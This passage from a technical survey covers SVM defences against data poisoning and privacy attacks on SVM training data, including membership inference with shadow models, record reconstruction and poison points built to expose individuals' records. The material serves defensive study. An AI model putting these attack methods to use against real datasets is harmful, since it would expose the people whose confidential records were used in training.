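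The attacker can make up some of the difference by moving the point further out. With the point at (5, 4), the second weight is −0.4 and the input's score falls to 0.31. Other attacks don't depend on C. An attack point at (10, 0) reduces both weights to zero for every value of C, because lowering C weakens the genuine points by the same factor as the poison. On harder data, a very low C also keeps the SVM from fitting real detail near the boundary.

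### Capping the loss

The hinge loss grows without limit, so one distant point can outweigh many ordinary ones. The ramp loss stops growing at a fixed level, for example

min(2, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)))

Suppose C = 1 and the attacker adds the point at 10. These are the values of the training objective for the original SVM and for one that classifies everything as legitimate:

| Loss | Original SVM (w = 0.33, b = 0) | Everything legitimate (w = 0, b = −1) |
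|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 4.39 | 4 |
| Ramp | 2.06 | 4 |

The useless SVM has a lower training objective than the original SVM under the hinge loss, but a higher one under the ramp loss, where the original's loss on the attack point is only 2.

The ramp loss makes the training problem non-convex, so a solver can stop at a poor solution. This example has a second local minimum at w = −0.33 and b = 2.33. That SVM fits the malicious points and the attack point perfectly but misclassifies both genuine legitimate points. Their losses are already at the cap, so a small change to the boundary doesn't reduce them, and a solver that starts nearby stays there. The objective there is 4.06, almost twice that of the best solution.

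Capping individual losses also gives little protection against several coordinated points. With two attack points at 10, the original SVM's ramp objective rises to 4.06, which is higher than the objective for labelling everything legitimate. Diakonikolas and colleagues make the same objection to limiting large losses, since coordinated poison often has a lower loss than genuine data. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, DBSCAN was more accurate on the real datasets than an SVM with a related loss, the rescaled hinge loss, and was more robust as the share of poison grew.

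### Weighting points by their surroundings

Weerasinghe and colleagues give each training point a weight βᵢ between 0.1 and 1 and cap its multiplier at Cβᵢ instead of C. A suspicious point stays in the training set but has less influence.

The weight depends on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. For k neighbours at distances r₁ to r_max, the estimate is

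LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_max)]

For example, a point inside a cluster with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4, while a point outside it with neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 has an LID of 7.1. Weerasinghe and colleagues divide a point's LID among neighbours with the same label by its LID among neighbours with the opposite label. This ratio tends to be high for a mislabelled point, because the point lies outside its supposed class and inside the other. For curved boundaries, they replace the ordinary distance with one computed from the Gaussian kernel, 1/k(x, xᵢ) − 1.

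To turn the ratio into a weight, the defender has to know how it is distributed among poisoned and genuine points. The defender was given both distributions in the experiments, but a real defender would have to estimate them, for example by simulating an attack or asking an expert to label a sample.

The table shows error rates averaged over attacks on 0 to 30 per cent of the training data, which contained between 364 and 1,500 points. The least-squares SVM is an older variant that penalises squared errors and spreads influence over all the training points. The OMNeT data come from a simulated radio network.

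| Data | Alfa-tilt label flips: SVM | Weighted SVM | Least-squares SVM | Gradient poisoning: SVM | Weighted SVM | Least-squares SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 17.1% | 6.6% | 16.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Acoustic | 43.9% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 28.1% | 28.8% |
| Ijcnn1 | 32.6% | 27.1% | 26.0% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| Seismic | 33.9% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 22.5% | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Splice | 30.5% | 26.6% | 30.6% | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.2% |
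| OMNeT | 42.8% | 37.7% | 22.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 28.3% |

Weerasinghe and colleagues report that the weighting reduces error by 10 per cent on average. Across all 48 combinations of dataset and attack in their results, the mean error falls from 24.3 to 21.2 per cent, or about 3 percentage points, so the 10 per cent makes sense only as a relative reduction. The weighting is fairly dependable, since it lowered the error in 46 of the 48 cases, but most of the damage often remains.

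The LID weighting works least well when much of the training data is poisoned. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, many mislabelled points have mislabelled neighbours, and the two distributions overlap. The method then gives nearly every point the same low weight, which amounts to training an ordinary SVM with a smaller C. The tests did not include attacks on the weighting itself, and Weerasinghe and colleagues leave attacks that take LID into account to future work.

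### Sever

Sever looks at how training points act together. Each point pulls on the weights through the gradient of its loss. For a linear SVM, the gradient is −yᵢxᵢ if the point has a positive hinge loss and zero otherwise. Poison that seriously changes the weights must pull hard in a common direction, and this leaves a trace even if each point looks ordinary. The version that Diakonikolas and colleagues tested works as follows:

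1. Train an SVM on all the remaining data.
2. Compute every point's gradient and subtract the average gradient of its class.
3. Find the direction along which these gradients vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove a fixed share of the highest-scoring points and repeat.

Suppose 10,000 genuine gradients each have 784 entries that vary by about 1, so a typical gradient has length 28. An attacker adds 100 points whose gradients all have length 15 and point in the same direction. These gradients are shorter than a typical one, so a filter based on length would keep them. But along their shared direction, they add 100 × 15² = 22,500 to a sum of squares that would otherwise be about 10,000. Sever finds that direction and gives each poisoned point a score of about 225, compared with about 1 for a typical genuine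 point.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a randomised version of Sever works with probability at least 9/10, provided the genuine gradients are not too spread out. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of features grows, but for the hinge loss it allows an extra loss that grows like ε^(1/4), where ε is the share of poison. With 1 per cent poison that is 0.32 before constants and logarithmic factors, so the bound is too loose to be much use for error rates of a few per cent.

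The spam experiment is more informative. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained linear SVMs on 4,137 Enron emails and poisoned them with the 2018 attack, trying 96 settings. Without poison the error rate was 3 per cent. With 1 per cent poison, Sever's worst error rate was 7.34 per cent, while the worst rates for the alternatives, which included filters based on distance, loss and gradient length, ranged from 13.43 to 20.48 per cent. Some of these filters did well against particular attacks, and no single attack defeated them all.

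With 3 per cent poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53 per cent. Its error stayed below 7 per cent for 42 of 48 attacks, but it failed against the other six because the SVM at first classified some poisoned points "correctly", so their gradients were zero. Sever could detect these points only after removing other poisoned points and retraining. A third round of removal brought the error for all six attacks down to at most 7.4 per cent, but Diakonikolas and colleagues added it after seeing the failures. A defender who doesn't know what the attack looks like can't tell how many rounds are enough.

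Sever also discards genuine data. In the experiment, the share of data to remove was based on the true amount of poison and allowed for all of it being in the smaller class. If that class made up 30 per cent of the data, 3 per cent poison would mean removing 10 per cent of each class. Computing time is a smaller concern, since each round needs only one more training run and one singular vector. The published results include the setting that hurt Sever most, but the attack was designed to get past common filters, not Sever in particular. Poison designed to spread its influence over many directions might be more effective.

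### Ensembles and projections

Bagging trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and takes a vote. It protects the vote if most samples contain little or no poison. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, a sample of 50 points contains no poison 61 per cent of the time, but a sample of 500 contains none less than 1 per cent of the time. Smaller samples therefore give better protection, but they also make the classifiers less accurate.

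RANSAC, another method in the Sever comparison, has the same problem. It fits models to random subsamples and keeps the best fit, so it needs at least one clean subsample. A model with thousands of features needs a subsample of thousands of points. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave RANSAC an unfair advantage by choosing its best model with hindsight, but it still performed poorly.

Laishram and Phoha object to the amount of computation required by an earlier bagging defence, which used between 3 and 50 classifiers. They also point out that its designers didn't test it against gradient poisoning or carefully chosen label flips.

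Projections reduce the number of features before training. *Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Weerasinghe, 2019) proposes projecting the data onto selected directions to shrink the attacker's changes. A random projection from 784 features to 100 shrinks a typical change to about 36 per cent of its length, but it shrinks the distance between the classes by about as much. The defence therefore helps only if the selected directions keep the classes apart and remove the poison, and the defender has to find such directions using data that may already contain poison.

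### Proving that poison can't succeed

The evidence for all these defences comes from tests against particular attacks. A certificate instead covers every attack up to a set size, and an ensemble is a simple way to get one. Suppose a fixed rule assigns each training point to one of 50 groups, and the defender trains one classifier per group. If 40 classifiers label an input malicious and 10 label it legitimate, an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to force a tie. Each added point affects only one group, so this takes at least 15 points. The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, gives a similar guarantee, but a statistical one.

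For a single SVM, the defender has to solve the attacker's two-level problem exactly. The SVM's optimality conditions make it possible to merge the two levels. Two yes-or-no variables per training point, pᵢ and qᵢ, record whether it lies beyond the margin, lies on the edge or violates the margin:

1 − M·qᵢ ≤ yᵢ·g(xᵢ) ≤ 1 + M·pᵢ

C·qᵢ ≤ αᵢ ≤ C·(1 − pᵢ)

Here M is a large constant. Setting pᵢ = 1 forces αᵢ to zero and lets the point lie beyond the margin. Setting qᵢ = 1 forces αᵢ to C and lets the point violate the margin. If both are zero, the point must lie on the edge of the margin. Together with the condition Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, these constraints describe a trained SVM, so they replace the inner training problem.

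Label flips add one more yes-or-no variable per point, for whether the attacker flips its label, and a limit on the number of flips. The kernel values don't change, and standard substitutions remove the products of variables. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and any upper limit it proves on the damage is a certificate that no attack within the flip limit can do more damage. If an attack's damage equals that upper limit, it is the worst possible attack.

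Earlier work used a kernel approximation to certify graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, against label flips. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026), Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues point out that this approximation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. Their method encodes each gradient descent update as a set of constraints, instead of encoding the optimality conditions. The certificate therefore covers one particular training run, with a fixed starting point and data order.

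Sosnin and colleagues tested it on linear models with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads for each problem:

| Data | Training points | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, two species | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 points with arbitrary ones |
| Halfmoons (artificial) | 100 | 9, computed from 2 | Flip labels |
| Diabetes progression (regression) | 320 | 10 | Alter up to 50 target values |

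On Halfmoons, the solver proved the exact worst-case damage only when fewer than six labels were flipped. There are 75 million ways to flip five of 100 labels, and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. For six or more flips, the method still gives a valid upper limit on the damage, but the true worst case may be smaller. The largest dataset is a regression problem, which is easier to encode because squared error needs no yes-or-no variables. The Iris run had only 16 updates, so its result doesn't certify an SVM trained until its weights settle.

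Faster methods are inexact. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a range that must contain each weight after every update, whatever the attacker does within the budget. The guarantee is always valid, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. On the small datasets in the 2026 tests, existing methods of this type certified an accuracy of 0 per cent.

### Assumptions, protection and cost

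| Defence | What it assumes | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and cluster filters | Poison lies apart from genuine points with the same label | Isolated or obviously mislabelled points, but not poison built to pass the filter | Some genuine data, and a guess at the amount of poison |
| Lower C or a capped loss | Each poisoned point does its damage alone | Single points with unusual influence, but not groups that act together | Detail near the boundary (lower C) or a non-convex training problem (capped loss) |
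| Weighting by LID | The defender knows what poisoned neighbourhoods look like | Part of the damage from label flips and gradient poisoning | Tuning for each dataset, and little benefit at a 30% flip rate |
| Sever | Genuine gradients are not too spread out | Most coordinated poison at shares of 1 to 3% in the spam test | Repeated training and some genuine data |
| Bagging and projections | Most samples are nearly clean, or the chosen directions exclude the poison | Small amounts of poison, with little testing against strong attacks | Many classifiers or lost features |
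| Ensemble certificates | Each poisoned point reaches only one classifier | Every attack below a proven number of points | Many classifiers, each trained on little data |
| Exact certificates | The attacker stays within the stated budget, and the training run is fixed where the proof encodes its steps | Every attack within the budget, if the proof succeeds | Up to an hour or more for about 100 training points |

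## What does a trained SVM reveal about its training data, and can noise hide it?

A kernel SVM stores complete copies of some of its training records, so anyone who obtains the model also obtains those records. A linear SVM doesn't have to store any, but its scores can still show whether a person's record was in the training set. Random noise, added to the weights or during training, limits what an attacker can learn. In tests from 2025, moving from weak to strong protection lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on datasets of about 10,000 records, and by 7 to 34 points on smaller ones.

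### Records inside the model

A kernel SVM scores an input by comparing it with every support vector, so the software has to store these vectors, which are training records. Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009) point out in *Learning in a Large Function Space* that releasing such an SVM reveals those records completely. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) trained SVMs on 2,000 images of clothing from two classes. The linear SVMs had an average of 121 support vectors (6 per cent of the training images), and those with a polynomial kernel had an average of 176 (9 per cent).

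Training records that aren't support vectors leave no trace, because the SVM would be the same without them. But the data's owner doesn't choose which records get this protection. The SVM keeps the borderline and mislabelled records, which in a medical dataset might belong to patients with unusual or misdiagnosed conditions.

The owner of a linear SVM can avoid the problem by releasing only w and b, which combine all the support vectors into one sum. However, some software stores the support vectors even when the kernel is linear, including the SVC class in the widely used scikit-learn library.

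### Inferring membership from scores

An attacker who can only query the SVM may still be able to tell whether a record was in its training set. The earlier one-feature SVM, trained on legitimate points at −4 and −3 and malicious ones at 3 and 4, gives an input at 3 a score of 1. Without the training point at 3, that score would be 0.71. An attacker who knows the other three points can compute both values and check which one the system returns. Hiding the scores doesn't prevent this, because removing the point also moves the boundary from 0 to 0.5. A query at 0.25 is therefore labelled malicious only if the point at 3 was in the training set.

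Sometimes the attacker can identify a training record without knowing the others. Support vectors with α between 0 and C score exactly 1 or −1. With detailed continuous features, a new record would hardly ever do so by chance, so a record with such a score was probably in the training data. With word counts, new records often score exactly 1 or −1. In the six-email example, any message with two more sales words than office words scores exactly 1.

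Narrow Gaussian kernels make membership especially easy to infer. If γ is so large that training points have almost no similarity to one another, every training point becomes a support vector. With equal numbers in each class and C = 1, each training record scores almost exactly 1 or −1, while a new record scores about 0. Han and Rubinstein recommended narrow kernels because they made evasion attacks fail, but that choice may reduce privacy.

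A more general attack uses shadow models, which the attacker trains to learn how membership affects the score:

1. Gather data similar to the target's training data.
2. Train many SVMs, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
3. Note the score that each SVM gives the record.
4. Query the target, and judge which of the two groups its score fits better.

Comparing each record with its own two groups matters because some records are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes several attacks that adjust for this. These attacks can require a lot of computation. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that the leading attacks train hundreds of shadow models. Their own attack trains a few models to imitate the target and needs less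 than 5 per cent of the computation.

There is little evidence about how well such attacks work on SVMs in practice. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet explored practical attacks on the privacy of an SVM's training data, and most of the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues concern neural networks.

Some organisations nevertheless have to judge the risk before they release an SVM. Trusted research environments, for example, give researchers access to confidential data, such as health records, and check every result before it leaves. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) provides software for checking models, including SVMs. The software warns researchers about risky settings before training and runs simulated attacks afterwards. One attack simulates a worst case by training an attack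 model on the target model's outputs for records already known to be in or out of the target's training data.

Another test covers attribute inference, where the attacker knows all but one value in a record and tries each possible value to see which makes the model most confident. A useful model may allow good guesses about people outside the training set too, so Smith and colleagues count a leak only if the attack has a higher success rate on training records than on test records.

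### Reconstructing a missing record

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study an attacker who has the model and every training record except one. They prove that this attacker can recover the missing record exactly if the model is a linear, ridge or logistic regression with an intercept (the equivalent of an SVM's b) and training reached the unique optimum.

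The proof relies on the gradient being zero at the optimum. Without a penalty on the weights, the prediction errors on all the training records therefore add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by any one feature. Suppose the errors on the known records add up to −0.2, and those errors multiplied by the first feature add up to −0.6. The missing record must then have an error of 0.2, and its error multiplied by its first feature must be 0.6, so that feature is 0.6/0.2 = 3. The attack works equally well whether or not the model overfits.

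The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a corner, but an SVM's optimality conditions can be almost as revealing. Suppose a linear SVM with w = (0.24, 0.32) and b = −1 separates its training data without error. The attacker knows every record but one, and the only known record on the edge of the margin is a legitimate one at (0, 0). The missing record must be the malicious support vector on the opposite edge. It lies in the direction of w from (0, 0) and scores 1, so it is at (3, 4).

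When several known records lie on the edge, the attacker doesn't know their multipliers, and more than one candidate for the missing record may fit. In the six-email example, an attacker who knows the SVM, C and every email except email 3 can work out that email 3 is spam and that its counts of sales and office words are (1, 2), (2, 1) or (2, 0). The true counts are (1, 2).

For harder cases, Biggio and colleagues suggest guessing the missing record, retraining, and adjusting the guess until the new SVM matches the real one. Checking a guess is easy because SVM training is deterministic. Balle and colleagues note that when training is deterministic, an attacker with two candidates for the missing record can train a model on each and see which matches the real one. Only randomness in training can prevent this, unless both candidates produce the same model.

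### Poison that exposes other records

An attacker who can add training points can make other people's records easier to detect. Suppose a one-feature SVM learns from a negative record at −4, a positive one at 6 and possibly a negative one at 0. The attacker wants to know whether the record at 0 is there, and adds a positive point at 1. If C is large enough for the SVM to separate the data without error, these are the results:

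| Poison at 1 | Record at 0 | Boundary | Prediction at 0 | Prediction at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Present | 3 | negative | negative |
| No | Absent | 1 | negative | positive |
| Yes | Present | 0.5 | negative | positive |
| Yes | Absent | −1.5 | positive | positive |

The poison lets an attacker find out whether the record at 0 was in the training set by querying that record. Without the poison, the prediction at 0 is negative whether or not the record was in the set. But the record would be a support vector even without the poison, so a query at 2 would also have revealed whether it was in the set.

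Poisoning makes a bigger difference to records that would otherwise leave no trace. Suppose there are two features, with a negative record at (0, 0), a positive one at (4, 0) and possibly a negative one at (−1, 3). The boundary is the line x₁ = 2 with or without the third record, so no query can detect it. The attacker then adds a positive point at (−0.5, 3.5). If the third record is present, it becomes a support vector and the SVM classifies (−1, 3) as negative; otherwise, the SVM classifies that point as positive.

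Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a poison point exists under these conditions:

- The SVM is linear and has the widest possible margin.
- A straight boundary can separate the training data without error.
- The attacker knows everything about the training set except whether the target record is in it.
- The target is "protruding", meaning that some straight boundary separates the classes, and a parallel boundary still separates them after the target's label is flipped.

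The poison makes the target a support vector if the target is in the training data, and leaves a wider margin if it is not. The attacker can determine membership with certainty by measuring how far the poison lies from the boundary. A record surrounded by others of its own class does not protrude, but Tramèr and colleagues note that few records are surrounded when there are many features.

The attacker needs the presence of the original record to change the trained SVM as much as possible. Adding correctly labelled copies of the record would reduce that change, because the SVM would then fit the record whether or not the original was in the training data.

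An attacker who isn't after a particular record can try to increase the number of support vectors. Tramèr and colleagues added 200 mislabelled images to the 2,000 clothing images. This raised the number of original images that became support vectors from 121 to 512 for the linear SVM and from 176 to 642 for the polynomial one. Anyone who obtained the poisoned polynomial SVM would have about a third of the original training images. The linear figure matters only if the owner releases the support vectors along with the weights.

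For an SVM trained on Texas hospital records, poisoned examples with random wrong labels helped membership inference slightly more than poisoned examples that all carried the same label.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy requires a randomised training method M. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible models,

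Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure ε-differential privacy.

This puts a ceiling on membership inference. Suppose an attacker wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the people who weren't in the training set. The table shows the largest share of actual members the attacker could then identify, ignoring δ:

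| ε | e^ε | Members identified, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection against membership inference, although real attacks may be much less successful than the guarantee allows. Reconstruction is harder because the attacker has to recover a whole record. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε too large to rule out membership inference can still prevent accurate reconstruction.

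The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the other records, and as Tramèr and colleagues point out, it also holds for poisoned datasets. Nothing an attacker computes from the released model can weaken it, but releasing more models trained on the same records does. If k models each have privacy ε, their combined guarantee is only kε.

### Adding noise to the weights

Output perturbation trains an ordinary SVM and adds noise to its weights before release. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one record. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that, for a linear SVM with F features, changing one record can change the weights by a total of at most

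4C′κ√F / n

where n is the number of training records, κ is the largest permitted length of a record, and C′ is n times the usual C. (They treat b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.) Their method divides this limit by ε and adds Laplace noise of that scale to every weight. Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and a standard deviation of 1.41 times its scale. The result is pure ε-differential privacy.

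Suppose there are 100 features, κ = 1, C′ = 10 and ε = 1. The noise scale is then 400/n:

| Training records | Noise scale per weight | Typical change to the score of an input of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.057 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.0057 |

The edges of the margin are at scores of 1 and −1, so the noise is serious with 1,000 records and hardly noticeable with 100,000. But this improvement requires C′ to stay fixed, which means lowering the usual C as the dataset grows. If C stays the same, so do the limit on each record's influence and the amount of noise.

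Gaussian noise can be much smaller if the designer accepts a nonzero δ. *Multi-Class Support Vector Machine with Differential Privacy* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses a tighter limit of 2C′/n on the Euclidean change in a two-class SVM's weights when κ = 1. With 1,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the typical change to the score in the example falls from 0.57 to about 0.075.

The owner draws this noise once, before releasing the model, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating queries, as they can with a classifier that randomizes each answer. It doesn't protect against evasion the way noise on the inputs is meant to.

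### Private kernel SVMs

Adding noise to the multipliers of a kernel SVM isn't enough, because computing a score still requires the support vectors themselves. Rubinstein and colleagues avoid this by replacing the kernel with random features:

1. Draw m random vectors ρ. For a Gaussian kernel, each entry comes from a normal distribution with variance 2γ.
2. Turn each record x into the 2m numbers cos(ρ·x) and sin(ρ·x), divided by √m.
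3. Train a linear SVM on these numbers.
4. Add Laplace noise to its 2m weights, and release them with the random vectors.

The product of two converted records is the average of cos(ρ·(x − z)) over the random vectors, which approaches exp(−γ‖x − z‖²) as m grows. The vectors don't depend on the training data, so publishing them reveals nothing about it.

More random vectors approximate the kernel better but require more noise. With 10,000 records and the same C′ and ε as before, 50 vectors give a typical error of up to 0.1 in each kernel value, and the noise typically changes the score by 0.057. With 5,000 vectors, the kernel error falls to 0.01, but the noise changes the score by 0.57. Rubinstein and colleagues also prove that no method can be strongly private and always stay very close to the ordinary SVM's scores.

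### Adding noise during training

Objective perturbation, which Chaudhuri and others introduced in 2011, adds noise to the training problem instead of the finished weights. Training minimises the usual objective plus v·w, where v is a random vector, and this shifts the solution in a random direction. Biggio and colleagues call the early results very promising, but note that the method doesn't allow losses that aren't differentiable everywhere, such as the hinge loss.

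The corner matters because it leaves a detectable pattern. Even after a random tilt, some training records may still score exactly 1 or −1. A model trained without such a record would almost never give it exactly that score, so no finite ε could cover the difference. A smoothed hinge loss removes the pattern. For example, with u = 1 − y·g(x), the designer can replace max(0, u) with

(u + √(u² + s²)) / 2

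where a small s keeps the curve close to the original.

Park and colleagues use this smoothed loss for gradient perturbation, which adds noise at every training step. They cap the length of each record's gradient at 1, average the gradients over a random batch, add Gaussian noise to the average and update the weights. Each step uses up some of the privacy allowance, so the designer has to fix the number of steps in advance or keep track of the total used.

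### What privacy costs in accuracy

Park and colleagues compared private SVMs on six datasets with more than two classes. The usual approach trains a separate SVM for each class and so uses every record several times. With 26 classes and a total allowance of ε = 1, each SVM gets only about 0.04. Park and colleagues instead train one SVM for all the classes together. These are some of the accuracies, with δ = 0.00001:

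| Data | Records | Classes | Rubinstein's method, ε = 1 | Park's output noise, ε = 1 | Park's gradient noise, ε = 1 | Park's gradient noise, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity sensors | 10,229 | 6 | 57.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 9,298 | 10 | 18.4% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 92.4% |
| Spoken letters | 1,560 | 26 | 5.3% | 26.2% | 50.1% | 84.0% |
| Vehicle outlines | 946 | 4 | 31.2% | 28.1% | 69.6% | 76.6% |
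| University web pages | 827 | 7 | 19.7% | 59.9% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Skin disease records | 366 | 6 | 24.0% | 71.1% | 90.5% | 97.6% |

The gradient noise results are for the version with adaptive step sizes. Reducing ε from 8 to 1 lowered its accuracy by about 3 points on the two largest datasets, 7 points on three of the smaller ones and 34 points on the spoken letters. Dataset size could explain these differences, but so could the number of classes, which is highest for the spoken letters. These figures exclude the accuracy already lost at ε = 8. Park and colleagues report that the average gap from an SVM without privacy was under 15 points at the weaker privacy settings and widened considerably at the stronger ones.

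The guarantees may be weaker than the stated values of ε. Park and colleagues chose training settings by testing many combinations, and don't mention counting that search towards the privacy allowance. Their proof for output noise holds only if every record has a length of at most 1, but they describe scaling the data with a min-max scaler, which normally puts each feature between 0 and 1. A digit with 256 features could then have a length of up to 16, and would need up to 16 times as much noise.

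Computing time is a minor cost for output noise, because adding the noise takes a negligible amount of time after training.

### A limit on poisoning

Differential privacy also protects against a few poisoned records, because no single record can change the distribution of trained models much. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this into a bound. Suppose the attacker wants to reduce some cost that is never negative, such as the chance that the trained SVM detects a particular piece of malware. After changing k records, the attacker can't reduce the expected cost below

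e^(−kε) × (its value on clean data)

The proof changes the records one at a time and applies the definition of differential privacy at each step. By the same argument, the chance of a miss can grow by at most a factor of e^(kε).

Suppose an SVM trained on clean data with pure ε-differential privacy misses the malware 5 per cent of the time, averaged over the random noise. The two limits together give the highest possible miss rate after poisoning:

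| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 95.3% | almost 100% |

The protection depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the data. If 3 per cent of a 10,000-record training set is poisoned, that is 300 records, far too many for either value of ε to protect against. Keeping the miss rate below about 12 per cent would require ε = 0.003. With the output noise from the earlier example, the typical change to the score would rise from 0.057 to about 19, making the SVM useless.

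The guarantee is weaker still when δ is above zero. Under pure differential privacy, an attacker cannot reduce a positive expected cost to exactly zero, however many records they poison, but with a nonzero δ the bound no longer rules this out once they control enough records.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on learners that use output or objective perturbation. The attacker knew the training data and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise itself. The attacks succeeded when the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the bound allows. Either differential privacy protects better than the theory guarantees, or researchers have not yet found stronger attacks.
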